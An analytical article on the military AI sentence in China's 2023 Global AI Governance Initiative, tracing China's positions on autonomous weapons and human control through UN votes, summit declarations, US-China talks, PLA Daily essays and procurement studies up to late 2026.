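# Military AI in China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023

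## What the Initiative says about military AI

The Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议) is a short statement of principles on artificial intelligence. China's president, Xi Jinping, announced it in Beijing on 18 October 2023, in his opening speech to the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure and trade programme. Most of the text concerns civilian matters such as safety testing, privacy, discrimination and poorer countries' share in the technology. In the one sentence on armed forces, China asks all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible with military AI. China is meanwhile building AI into its own forces on a large scale, which raises the question of what the sentence commits it to and whether it is sincere.

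The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission. Intelligentization (智能化) is the PLA's programme to build AI and autonomous systems into weapons, command and training. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, though China uses a narrower definition. The label on a Chinese weapon is weak evidence of what it can do. Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, noted that systems advertised as "autonomous" (自主) or "intelligentized" had so far built on older strengths in unmanned craft and missiles, and that their sophistication was hard to evaluate.

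The Initiative is a proposal with no signatories. It creates no legal duties and no body to monitor compliance, and it introduces its list of principles with the words "we would like to suggest the following". Zhang (2023), in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, sent it to the UN Secretary-General "for your reference" and asked for its circulation as a General Assembly document, which requires no vote and does not imply that other states agree. The letter places the Initiative under five agenda items, which include cybercrime and the Biological Weapons Convention but not conventional weapons, the heading under which diplomats discuss autonomous weapons. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published on the day of the speech, does not include military use among the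 Initiative's "core components".

On 17 October, the US government tightened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explains that a chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", and that the requirement also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The bureau gave military AI as a main reason, since advanced AI could improve the speed and accuracy of military decisions, planning and logistics. Digital Watch's *China launches global AI governance initiative* points out that Xi announced the Initiative a day later. Directly after the paragraph containing the sentence on military AI, China objects to such measures, criticising "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that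 disrupt the AI supply chain. The timing doesn't show that Beijing wrote the text in reply, because the two announcements were only hours apart, allowing for the time difference, and the drafters had had a year to object to the original American controls of October 2022.

### The military sentence

The official English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that all countries, "especially major countries, should adopt a prudent and responsible attitude" toward "the research, development, and application of AI technologies in the military field". In the ministry's Chinese original, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, the key words are 尤其是大国 (especially major countries), 应该 (should) and 慎重负责 (prudent and responsible), which modifies 态度 (attitude).

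The English version of the paragraph uses "must" for the principle of developing AI for good, but "should" when it discusses the military. This difference comes from the translation, since the Chinese uses 应 and then 应该, two forms of the same word. Both are weaker than 必须, the usual term for an obligation.

大国 is the ordinary Chinese word for a great power. The drafters presumably had the United States in mind, but China can hardly exempt itself, because its leaders regularly call it a 负责任大国 (responsible major country). Xi (2026) did so again in *Full text*, the transcript of his speech to that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. So the sentence covers China, but only as one country among all. It doesn't use the first person, and China recommends the norm to the world without adding that the PLA already follows it.

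The Initiative's sentence on military AI calls for a prudent attitude but does not specify what conduct would breach that norm. A government that spends heavily on drone swarms can maintain that it does so prudently, and nothing in the wording would let an outsider show otherwise. The sentence does not ban any weapon, require a person to approve an attack, or call for reporting. It also does not mention international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and restrict how armies may fight, although the same paragraph opens with a general call to respect "the relevant international laws", which would in principle include it.

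The phrase "human control" appears two paragraphs after the Initiative's passage on military AI, in a passage about grading and testing AI by risk that doesn't mention weapons. There China asks "R&D entities" (研发主体), the firms and institutes that develop AI, to make their systems more explainable and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". One can argue that the clause covers weapons at the design stage, since a military laboratory is also an R&D entity, but it doesn't address what a commander may leave to a machine in battle. In the paragraph between these two passages, China affirms that all countries have equal rights "to develop and use AI", without distinguishing civilian from military use.

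### The older and fuller text

Almost two years before the Initiative, on 13 December 2021, China submitted a much more specific paper on military AI to a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum in Geneva where states discuss autonomous weapons. The state news agency Xinhua (2021) reported that Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, called the paper China's first proposal on regulating military AI and the first of its kind in the CCW.

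The Initiative's sentence on military AI is a shortened copy of the first demand in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). Both call on countries, "especially major countries", to develop and apply military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Initiative leaves out the rest of the 2021 sentence, which said countries should also "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" and prevent miscalculation, escalation and damage to the strategic balance. China doesn't define absolute military advantage, but from the context it means a superiority large enough to upset the balance between the major powers.

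The Initiative also omits the rest of the 2021 paper's military content. In that paper, China wrote that weapon systems "must be under human control" and that efforts must be made to ensure people can suspend them at any time. New weapons and methods of warfare had to comply with humanitarian law. Armies had to train their operators, hold humans ultimately responsible, and avoid the premature use of technologies that might have serious consequences. China assumed countries would keep "developing advanced weapon systems" and asked only that they never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. Still, officials could check weapon designs against the 2021 list, which they could not do with the Initiative.

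It looks very much as if the Initiative was adapted from the 2021 paper on military AI, with most of the military content removed. Both texts begin with the rapid development of AI and the opportunities and risks it brings. Both then turn to the troubled state of world peace, use the phrase "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security, and call for consensus through dialogue. In 2021 the purpose of that consensus was to prevent disasters caused by military AI, while in 2023 it was to make AI benefit humanity. The control clause changed in the same way, from covering weapon systems to covering the products of R&D entities.

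In February 2023, the Chinese government published *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), which sets out in more detail a broader security programme that Xi had launched the year before. AI is fifteenth of its twenty priorities for cooperation. China notes there that it has issued position papers on military applications of AI and on AI ethics, offers to talk with others, and supports an international mechanism with norms "based on extensive consensus". The entry doesn't use the phrase "prudent and responsible" or set any requirement for weapons. Elsewhere, the paper gives major countries "particularly important responsibilities" for peace, but it ties these to the UN Charter and good faith between states, not to technology.

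The Initiative did not change China's position on military AI. A small sign of this is that the Chinese text has 我们重申 ("we reiterate") where the English has "We call on all countries" to exchange information and prevent risks. The speaker, however, was more senior and the audience larger. A phrase from disarmament diplomacy in Geneva now appeared in an initiative under the name of the head of state, who also chairs the Central Military Commission, but without the clauses that had given it content. Omitting those clauses was not a retreat, because a general statement on AI does not repeal a specialised one, and China has continued to cite both.

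### What China added after 2023

At a press conference on 30 November 2023, about six weeks after Xi's announcement, a journalist asked the defence ministry's spokesman, Senior Colonel Wu Qian, about reports that China and the United States might agree to limit military AI. Wu repeated the Initiative's sentence on military AI nearly word for word and added that China was ready to work with others to keep the weapons concerned under human control. *China's Defense Ministry calls for 'prudent and responsible' approach to AI* (Jiang, 2023) translates this as "ensure absolute human control", but the Chinese in *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (Ministry of National Defense, 2023) is 永远处于人类控制之下, "always under human control". "Absolute" suggests a high degree of control, perhaps with a person in charge of every step, while the Chinese wording concerns duration and leaves the degree open. Wu also presented control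 as something on which China would seek consensus with others, not as a rule already in force in the PLA. He objected to using an advantage in AI against other countries' sovereignty and territorial security, wording that on Beijing's reading does not cover Taiwan, which it regards as Chinese territory.

A fuller statement followed in April 2025, after the UN General Assembly had asked states for their views on military AI. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, quotes the military sentence and restores much of the 2021 list. It says that countries should not seek absolute military advantage through AI and should prevent an arms race. It also says that weapon systems must be under human control and that military applications must comply with humanitarian law. But the sentence on absolute advantage opens with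 "While enhancing their legitimate defense capabilities", and the paper adds that measures against risk should not hinder innovation. China does not say where legitimate defence ends and absolute advantage begins. Under this wording, a country that considers itself behind its main rival could keep building up its military AI for a long time before it neared the limit.

One demand in the 2021 paper, that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, does not appear in the 2025 submission or in the later statements below. It was the paper's most concrete demand, since an engineer can test for it.

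China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), the sequel to the Initiative, came out three months after that submission. None of its thirteen points, which range from energy efficiency to public literacy in AI, mentions military use. In his Shanghai speech of July 2026, Xi asked that AI be "always under human control" as a general precaution and did not bring up weapons. When he listed what China had done since proposing the Initiative, he named a UN resolution on capacity building, two cooperation plans and a new World AI Cooperation Organization. China seems to raise military AI where diplomats discuss arms and security, but not where the audience is developing countries and industry. The Initiative is the exception, since it is meant for the latter audience but includes a sentence on military AI.

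China published an arms control white paper in November 2025, following earlier ones in 1995 and 2005. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, it is the first with a full chapter on emerging fields, including AI. In the English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the section on military AI cites both the Initiative and the 2021 paper, and repeats the requirements of human control and humanitarian law. The reason it gives for human control, "to prevent unauthorized actions", has as much to do with military discipline as with ethics. The section doesn't mention absolute military advantage.

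China also uses the white paper to describe its own conduct. It states that it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", which is the closest the series comes to a pledge. The same sentence adds that China instead "advances its military intelligence" (meaning AI in the armed forces, not espionage) in line with worldwide military trends and its own defence needs. Any participant in an arms race could describe its programme in those terms. The pledge concerns China's motive for building military AI and sets no limit on what it builds.

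In 2026 Chinese officials began to speak more about whether humans or AI should make military decisions. On 11 March a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, answered a question about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. In remarks carried by Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, he said that giving algorithms power over life and death erodes ethical restraint and accountability in war. Jiang used the principle to criticise the United States, but on 23 September Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, presented it to the Security Council as a rule for all countries. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), Fu called for a prudent and responsible attitude, opposed the use of such weapons for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians, and said that humans must always keep the final power of decision (最终决策权). This is a stronger requirement than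 "control", because a general can claim to control a weapon that picks its own targets. It doesn't specify whether humans must decide only on the launch of an operation or on each strike. Fu addressed the Council again on 24 November, in a debate on technology and conflict resolution, and the report in Xinhua's *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026) includes only the general formula that AI should stay under human control.

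The table shows which points China put to other states in each text. A "yes" means that the text includes the point, not that the point is binding.

| Text | Prudent and responsible | No absolute military advantage | Weapons under human control | Humanitarian law | No arms race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW position paper, Dec 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with suspension at any time | Yes | Yes |
| Security concept paper, Feb 2023 | No | No | No | No | No |
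| The Initiative, Oct 2023 | Yes | No | No, only AI in general | No, only "relevant international laws" | No |
| Defence ministry, Nov 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Submission to the UN, Apr 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | No | No | No | No | No |
| White paper, AI section, Nov 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, also as China's own conduct |
| Security Council speech, Sept 2026 | Yes | No | Humans keep the final decision | Not by name; opposes attacks on civilians | Yes |

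The most recent statement comes from the PLA. On 6 December 2026, on the eve of China's largest air show, its air force held a seminar in the southern city of Zhuhai for officials from more than thirty countries. Xinhua's *Chinese Air Force calls for peaceful development of unmanned intelligence* (2026) quotes an air force official on the need to work together on governance, and reports that the service wants closer coordination on rules and an open multilateral platform. The report does not mention human control or limits on any weapon. The organisers also held a showcase of unmanned products, where participants could discuss modular design and low-cost development. The air force was to display its own unmanned and intelligent equipment at the air show.

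## What China has signed, voted for and declined

China's principles constrain it little while they appear only in its own documents. Its votes and signatures are better evidence of its position, because other governments help write the texts and can hold Beijing to them. Since 2018 China has faced such choices in the CCW, at the UN General Assembly, at a series of summits and in talks with the United States. It has seldom opposed limits on military AI outright, but it has accepted very few that would affect weapons its military might want.

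### The five-part definition

The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. When its expert group on autonomous weapons met in Geneva in April 2018, China seemed to move ahead of the other major powers. Its delegation told Stop Killer Robots (2018), which campaigns for a treaty, that China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them. The other four permanent members of the Security Council rejected any move to negotiate new law. But a ban on use alone would let a state design, build and stockpile the weapons, and other states would learn of a breach only in wartime.

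The offer also depended on what China meant by "fully autonomous". Lawfare, a website on law and national security, noted that a Chinese position paper released a few days earlier had not backed a ban and had defined the weapons very narrowly. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats that definition almost unchanged. It lists five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

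1. **Lethality:** the weapon carries a sufficient charge, or other means, to kill.
2. **Autonomy:** humans do not intervene or exercise control "during the entire process of executing a task".
3. **Impossibility of termination:** once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its own functions beyond what people expected.

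China proposes to ban only weapons that have all five features. At the CCW meeting of July 2022, Canada objected that the stress on lethality could allow non-lethal autonomous weapons. China insisted in reply that the five features must be taken together, according to *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (Acheson, 2022).

An example shows how much this leaves out. An operator sends a small drone with an explosive charge to a stretch of the front. The drone searches for armoured vehicles, selects one and dives at it without human approval, though the operator can recall it until the last moment. This is an autonomous weapon under the usual definition. The table shows how China's five tests apply to this drone, and to the same drone after the enemy has jammed its radio link.

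| Feature | Drone that the operator can recall | Same drone with its link jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy during the entire task | No, the operator can intervene | Arguable, since the operator had control at first |
| Impossibility of termination | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No, it attacks only what its software classes as an armoured vehicle | No |
| Evolution | No, the developers fixed its software before launch | No |

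The recallable drone has one of the five features and the jammed drone has three at most, so the ban would cover neither. It also wouldn't cover the same drone built without a radio link. To break the ban, an army would have to build a weapon that attacks anything it meets and also changes its own functions in ways nobody foresaw. Such a weapon would endanger the army's own troops, and humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would deprive China, or anyone else, of very little.

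China also describes "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which may be highly autonomous but must always be under human control. People must be able to suspend them at any time, and their use must respect the legal duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep harm proportionate and take precautions. The recallable drone could qualify if it recognised its targets reliably. The jammed drone isn't acceptable, because nobody can suspend it, but it isn't prohibited either, because China applies the prohibition only to weapons with all five features. This is a serious gap, since armies routinely jam each other's drones. Even for acceptable weapons, China wants countries to decide on their own measures "based on their own national situation".

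China's case for a narrow definition has some merit. China argues that much of the technology has civilian uses, and that a wider discussion will make agreement harder. A reconnaissance drone can fly with great autonomy without raising humanitarian concerns. A weapon can also automate some links in the "killing chain", the steps from observation to attack, without becoming indiscriminate. On this view, a general ban would harm countries' legitimate defence and perhaps their peaceful use of the technology. China also wants negotiators to distinguish offensive from defensive systems, and weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people.

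China names the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a model. The protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not range-finders or other military lasers, so it is a fair precedent for a narrow ban that states can agree on. It covers use and transfer but not development or production, which is close to the distinction China made in 2018. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because blinding lasers were practical weapons that some countries were already developing, whereas hardly any army would order a weapon with all five of China's features.

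Other governments have also proposed to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Acheson reports that in 2022 seven European states suggested outlawing lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". That ban would not cover the recallable drone either, but it could cover weapons that are neither indiscriminate nor able to learn by themselves. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, goes much further, calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on any that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Türk's rule would forbid the drone if it hunted soldiers instead of vehicles, even with a working recall link.

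China made one concession between 2018 and 2022. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 3*, it proposed in 2018 that any definition of a lethal autonomous weapon include the five features, which would have excluded weapons without them from the talks. In 2022 it used the features to identify only the worst kind of autonomous weapon and accepted that states should also regulate other kinds.

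### Treaty talks and UN votes

China says it would eventually accept a treaty on autonomous weapons. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs backed negotiations on a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", but did not say how to judge when they are. It called the CCW the most appropriate forum, and China's *Working paper* (2025) repeated this in November, along with a call to balance "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns". China's stated position is more open than that of the United States, which opposes a binding agreement, but negotiating in the CCW would let Russia, the United States or China itself veto any result.

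On 5 September 2026, the parties to the talks agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the number of countries at 128, the whole membership, so China must at least have let the text pass. At the review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, the parties failed to agree to negotiate a treaty and extended the talks until 2028. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from big arms producers "like the US and Russia". Because others objected, China did not need to use its veto, so the failure is weak evidence of whether it would have accepted a treaty.

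General Assembly resolutions aren't binding either, but no state can block them, and a vote records each government's position. On 1 November 2023, two weeks after Xi announced the Initiative, the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons. The Committee called the matter urgent and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The vote was 164 to 5, with China among the 8 abstainers, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The United States voted in favour. Russia voted against and complained that the resolution would undermine the CCW.

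By the end of 2025 the American position had moved past China's. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) gives the results of three votes held in the full Assembly on 1 December:

- **Autonomous weapons:** 164 in favour, 6 against and 7 abstentions. China abstained, and the United States voted against.
- **Military AI in general:** 167 in favour, 5 against and 5 abstentions. The United States voted against. China was neither an opponent nor an abstainer, so it either voted in favour, which is more likely, or took no part.
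- **AI in the command of nuclear weapons:** 118 in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all voted against, which leaves China as the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that did not. It may have been among the many abstainers.

The resolution on autonomous weapons called on the CCW's parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". China probably abstained more because it thought conditions for negotiating were not yet mature than because it was hostile to the subject. The resolution on military AI only arranged informal exchanges among states in Geneva, so China would have given up nothing by voting for it.

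Majorities for the autonomous weapons resolution have been stable. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) gives the committee total for 2024, and the group's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* apparently refers to the autumn 2026 vote. These totals do not show how China voted in either year.

### Summits and the American declaration

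In February 2023, eight months before the Initiative, China and more than fifty other governments joined a "call to action" at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organised in The Hague. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) reports that every permanent member of the Security Council joined except Russia, which the organisers had not invited. The signatories committed in general terms to responsible military AI, promised to continue the dialogue and invited states to develop national frameworks.

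China endorsed the summit text in The Hague but not the ones that followed in Seoul and A Coruña, Spain. In Seoul, in September 2024, 61 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". China attended but did not endorse it. In A Coruña, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and both China and the United States declined. The refusal in Seoul is more telling, because the United States, China's main rival, had accepted that text. Beijing may dislike endorsing rules drafted by American allies, although that did not stop it in The Hague.

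China has also stayed out of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States presented at the Hague summit and revised that November. The declaration isn't binding and bans no weapon. A Stop Killer Robots official called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". Under its text (AGORA, 2023), governments should carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-risk systems, test them throughout their service life, train their users, and be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

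Much of this resembles what China had asked for in its 2021 paper, including training and the power to suspend a weapon, so the content alone does not explain China's absence. One likely reason is its reluctance to join an American project. Another is that endorsing states promise to "release appropriate information" on how they carry out the measures. The word "appropriate" leaves governments much freedom over what to release, but the promise would still give outsiders grounds to ask how the PLA tests and supervises its systems. Nothing in China's own papers gives them such grounds.

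| Text or vote | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, Feb 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Did not endorse | Author |
| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, Nov 2023 | Abstained | In favour |
| REAIM blueprint, Sept 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| UN vote on autonomous weapons, Dec 2025 | Abstained | Against |
| UN vote on military AI, Dec 2025 | In favour or not voting | Against |
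| UN vote on AI in nuclear command, Dec 2025 | Not against | Against |
| REAIM declaration, Feb 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Until 2024 China was clearly more reluctant than the United States. Since then the United States has opposed texts on which China abstained, or which China may have supported. This makes China look more cooperative, although it voted the same way on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2025.

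### Agreements with the United States

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's access to the technology.

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest limit on military AI that China has accepted together with its main rival. It is a political statement with no means of verification, and it covers only that decision. A military could still let AI detect an incoming attack, assess it and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. The UN resolution of December 2025 went further and demanded human control and oversight of the whole command and communications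 system for nuclear weapons.

The White House's account of the Lima meeting also said that the two leaders stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The United States thus endorsed the Initiative's own wording, which is too vague to commit a government to much.

In September 2026, Xi and President Donald Trump held a three-day summit in Washington. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. China's foreign ministry also said that the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them. They had not yet signed it, and the ministry's one-page statement gave few details. Neither government said that the AI channel would cover weapons.

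These channels could help if the two sides do use them for military incidents. An unmanned aircraft that strays or fires by mistake is more dangerous when neither side can tell whether the other intended it, and a working line between the two militaries would let commanders ask. Such an agreement would be easier for China to accept than a limit on the PLA's equipment, because neither side would have to give up a weapon or reveal how it works. For the same reason, it would be weaker evidence of restraint.

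Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the commitment in three ways: humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, it should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no "major military operation should be launched" without a human involved. Bessent called the technology "SI", for "super intelligence". The White House had said in September that both leaders agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

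This is one side's spoken account, from a finance minister, and the quoted remarks do not refer to a written text. It is therefore weaker evidence of a Chinese commitment than a statement from Beijing would be. The substance is still plausible, because in September Fu Cong had told the Security Council that humans must always keep the final power of decision, which is a stricter standard than being "involved".

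Bessent's last version would permit a general to order an offensive and send a thousand drones that choose their own targets, because a human would have launched the operation. The second version would also permit this if each strike counted as minor. Only the first, which covers any decision, would require a person to take part when a drone picks a vehicle to attack. Bessent did not define "major", and a government could apply the word to the start of a war, to a strike on another nuclear power or to any attack that kills people.

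## What the PLA plans, writes and buys

How much an understanding like the one in Shenzhen would restrain China depends on what the PLA wants to do with AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes the PLA's modernisation as a sequence of three programmes. Mechanization (机械化) gave the force advanced machinery. Informatization (信息化) links that machinery through networks, information systems and data. Intelligentization uses AI to analyse the data so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely. The programmes overlap, and the PLA is still working on informatization while it pursues intelligentization. In practice, intelligentization covers drone swarms, software that recognises targets, decision support for commanders, and simulation for training.

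The Party leadership made intelligentization a goal in 2017, when Xi told the 19th Party Congress that the PLA should achieve basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and that it should also speed up intelligentization. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) traces the goal through the 2019 defence white paper to the 14th Five-Year Plan, in which the leadership directed the military to develop mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. At the 2022 congress Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities, as Oxford Analytica also records. The motive is partly to catch up. Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake [competitors] on the curve". Bresnick found in 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance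 on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and deliberately kept its definitions vague.

Xi renewed the instruction on 30 July 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's leading body. According to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for the gradual creation of "an intelligent military system" (逐步构建智能化军事体系 in Xinhua's Chinese account). He also urged the PLA to meet its goals for 2027, the centenary of its founding, but the Chinese account gives no deadline for the intelligent system.

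Xi described combat capability as the test of modernisation and asked for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation". Such testing checks whether equipment works in war, which only partly overlaps with checking whether it is safe. Neither account of the session includes a call for prudence or human control, though Xi had asked for human control in Shanghai the same month. News summaries leave things out, so this is weak evidence that he made no such call at the session.

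### The human role in PLA Daily

Signed articles in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the armed forces, show which ideas officers and military researchers may argue for in public. They are not orders, and they don't establish what the PLA has adopted. Several on AI appeared in the autumn of 2026. One of them, *浅析AI赋能机理* (3 November 2026), presents the study of how AI strengthens a force as the key to gaining an advantage in combat.

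A longer article followed on 12 November. *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* (Sheng, Liang and Song, 2026) describes how a whole combat system becomes intelligent. At first, an army adds AI to its existing structure and gets local improvements. Later, it reorganises its command and units around the technology. Eventually, the system can sense, decide, coordinate and improve itself. The article gives no dates and doesn't place the PLA at any stage.

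Sheng and colleagues describe the human role with three terms also common in Western writing. A human "in the loop" (人在环内) approves each step before the machine acts. A human "on the loop" (人在环上) watches the machine act and can step in. With the human "out of the loop" (人在环外), the machine adapts and acts without human approval or supervision. They expect armies to move from the first arrangement to the second and "ultimately perhaps" to the third. People would then design the system's rules and serve as its "final arbiter" (最终裁决者) rather than operate it.

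They call the mechanism empowerment by rules. Before the fighting, commanders write common rules of engagement, limits of authority and patterns of coordination. Through these rules, they delegate decisions to many "micro-decision centres", each of which then senses, judges, decides and acts by itself. The aim is speed, and a force that keeps working after it loses a headquarters.

A commander might authorise a group of drones to attack any armoured vehicle inside a marked area for two hours. A human has written the rule and may be able to cancel it, but the software picks the vehicles and nobody looks at them first. Whether this meets Fu Cong's demand that humans keep the final power of decision depends on whether the rule or each strike counts as the decision. It is even harder to reconcile being the final arbiter with being out of the loop, since an arbiter has to see a case before ruling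 on it, and the paper doesn't explain how a human can be both.

Sheng and colleagues also want the system to keep learning during a war, "like a living organism". This comes close to the last of China's five features of an unacceptable weapon, evolution beyond what people expected, though that feature alone would not bring a weapon under the ban. An army that updates its software during a battle would have less time to find out how the new version behaves.

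Other PLA Daily writers give people a larger role. *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* (2026), published on 24 November, proposes that the human brain make qualitative judgements and the machine quantitative ones (人脑定性、机器定量). Algorithms would take over the heavy analysis, leaving commanders to concentrate on strategy, values and creative thinking. But the same algorithms would also judge which reports are reliable, screen out the rest and rank what remains before the commander sees it. According to the article, this expands understanding in war from what people can comprehend to what machines can calculate. The commander would still make the decision but would have fewer ways to check the information behind it.

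On 3 December PLA Daily published an essay on the skills commanders need to respond to algorithms. It argues that human wisdom is irreplaceable in decisions about war because people understand complex situations, make value judgements and bear ultimate responsibility. So the paper's contributors agree that humans should keep authority at the top, but they differ over how far down the chain of decisions it should reach. Neither of the two long November articles calls for a person to approve every strike.

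### Procurement

Buying records are closer to practice than essays, since a military presumably wants what it pays for. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, published two studies of such records: the one by Probasco and colleagues, and the earlier *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025). The news agency Reuters published an investigation in October 2025. The three used different records, which support different conclusions.

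| Study | Records | Period | What a record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 notices of contract awards | Jan 2023 to Dec 2024 | The PLA chose a supplier |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 requests for proposals | Jan 2023 to Dec 2024 | The PLA asked for a product |
| Reuters | Hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records | About two years to Oct 2025 | Someone was working on an idea or wanted to buy it |

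None of these records shows that a system reached a unit or worked once there. Both CSET studies also rely on unclassified documents and count things like virtual reality platforms and data management as "AI-related".

McFaul and colleagues found that 1,560 organisations had won at least one contract and 338 had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of the repeat winners were firms that report no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. Still, eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most awards were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defence sector. Awards rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

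The 2,090 notices that give a value total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each on average, a small sum next to the several hundred billion dollars China spends on its military each year. Most of the contracts wouldn't pay for producing a major weapon, which fits a force that is trying out many tools at once. The total excludes whatever the PLA spends on secret programmes.

In the requests, Probasco and colleagues found the PLA seeking AI for every domain of warfare, including space, cyber operations and the manipulation of opinion, for which it wanted systems to make and detect deepfakes. It also asked for software to predict unrest and political tension from news and social media. Many requests concerned finding ships and submarines, where the United States is strong.

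American doctrine divides an attack into six steps: finding a target, fixing its position and identity, tracking it, choosing the weapon and the moment, engaging, and assessing the damage. Most of the targeting requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned the last. This would be consistent with a military that lets machines find targets but leaves the decision to attack to people. This is weak evidence, though, because the study found no requests for major weapon systems and largely left out requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, which CSET plans to treat separately. Weapon autonomy would be most likely to appear in those requests.

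In one relevant request, the PLA wanted a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Nobody can steer 80 aircraft individually, so the software would have to do most of the flying. The study doesn't report whether the aircraft would carry weapons or who would approve an attack. Readers can't look this up because the requests are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual documents.

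Many requests set a deadline of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think the short deadlines and small budgets suggest prototypes and quick trials. They say they cannot tell how successfully the PLA is adopting the results.

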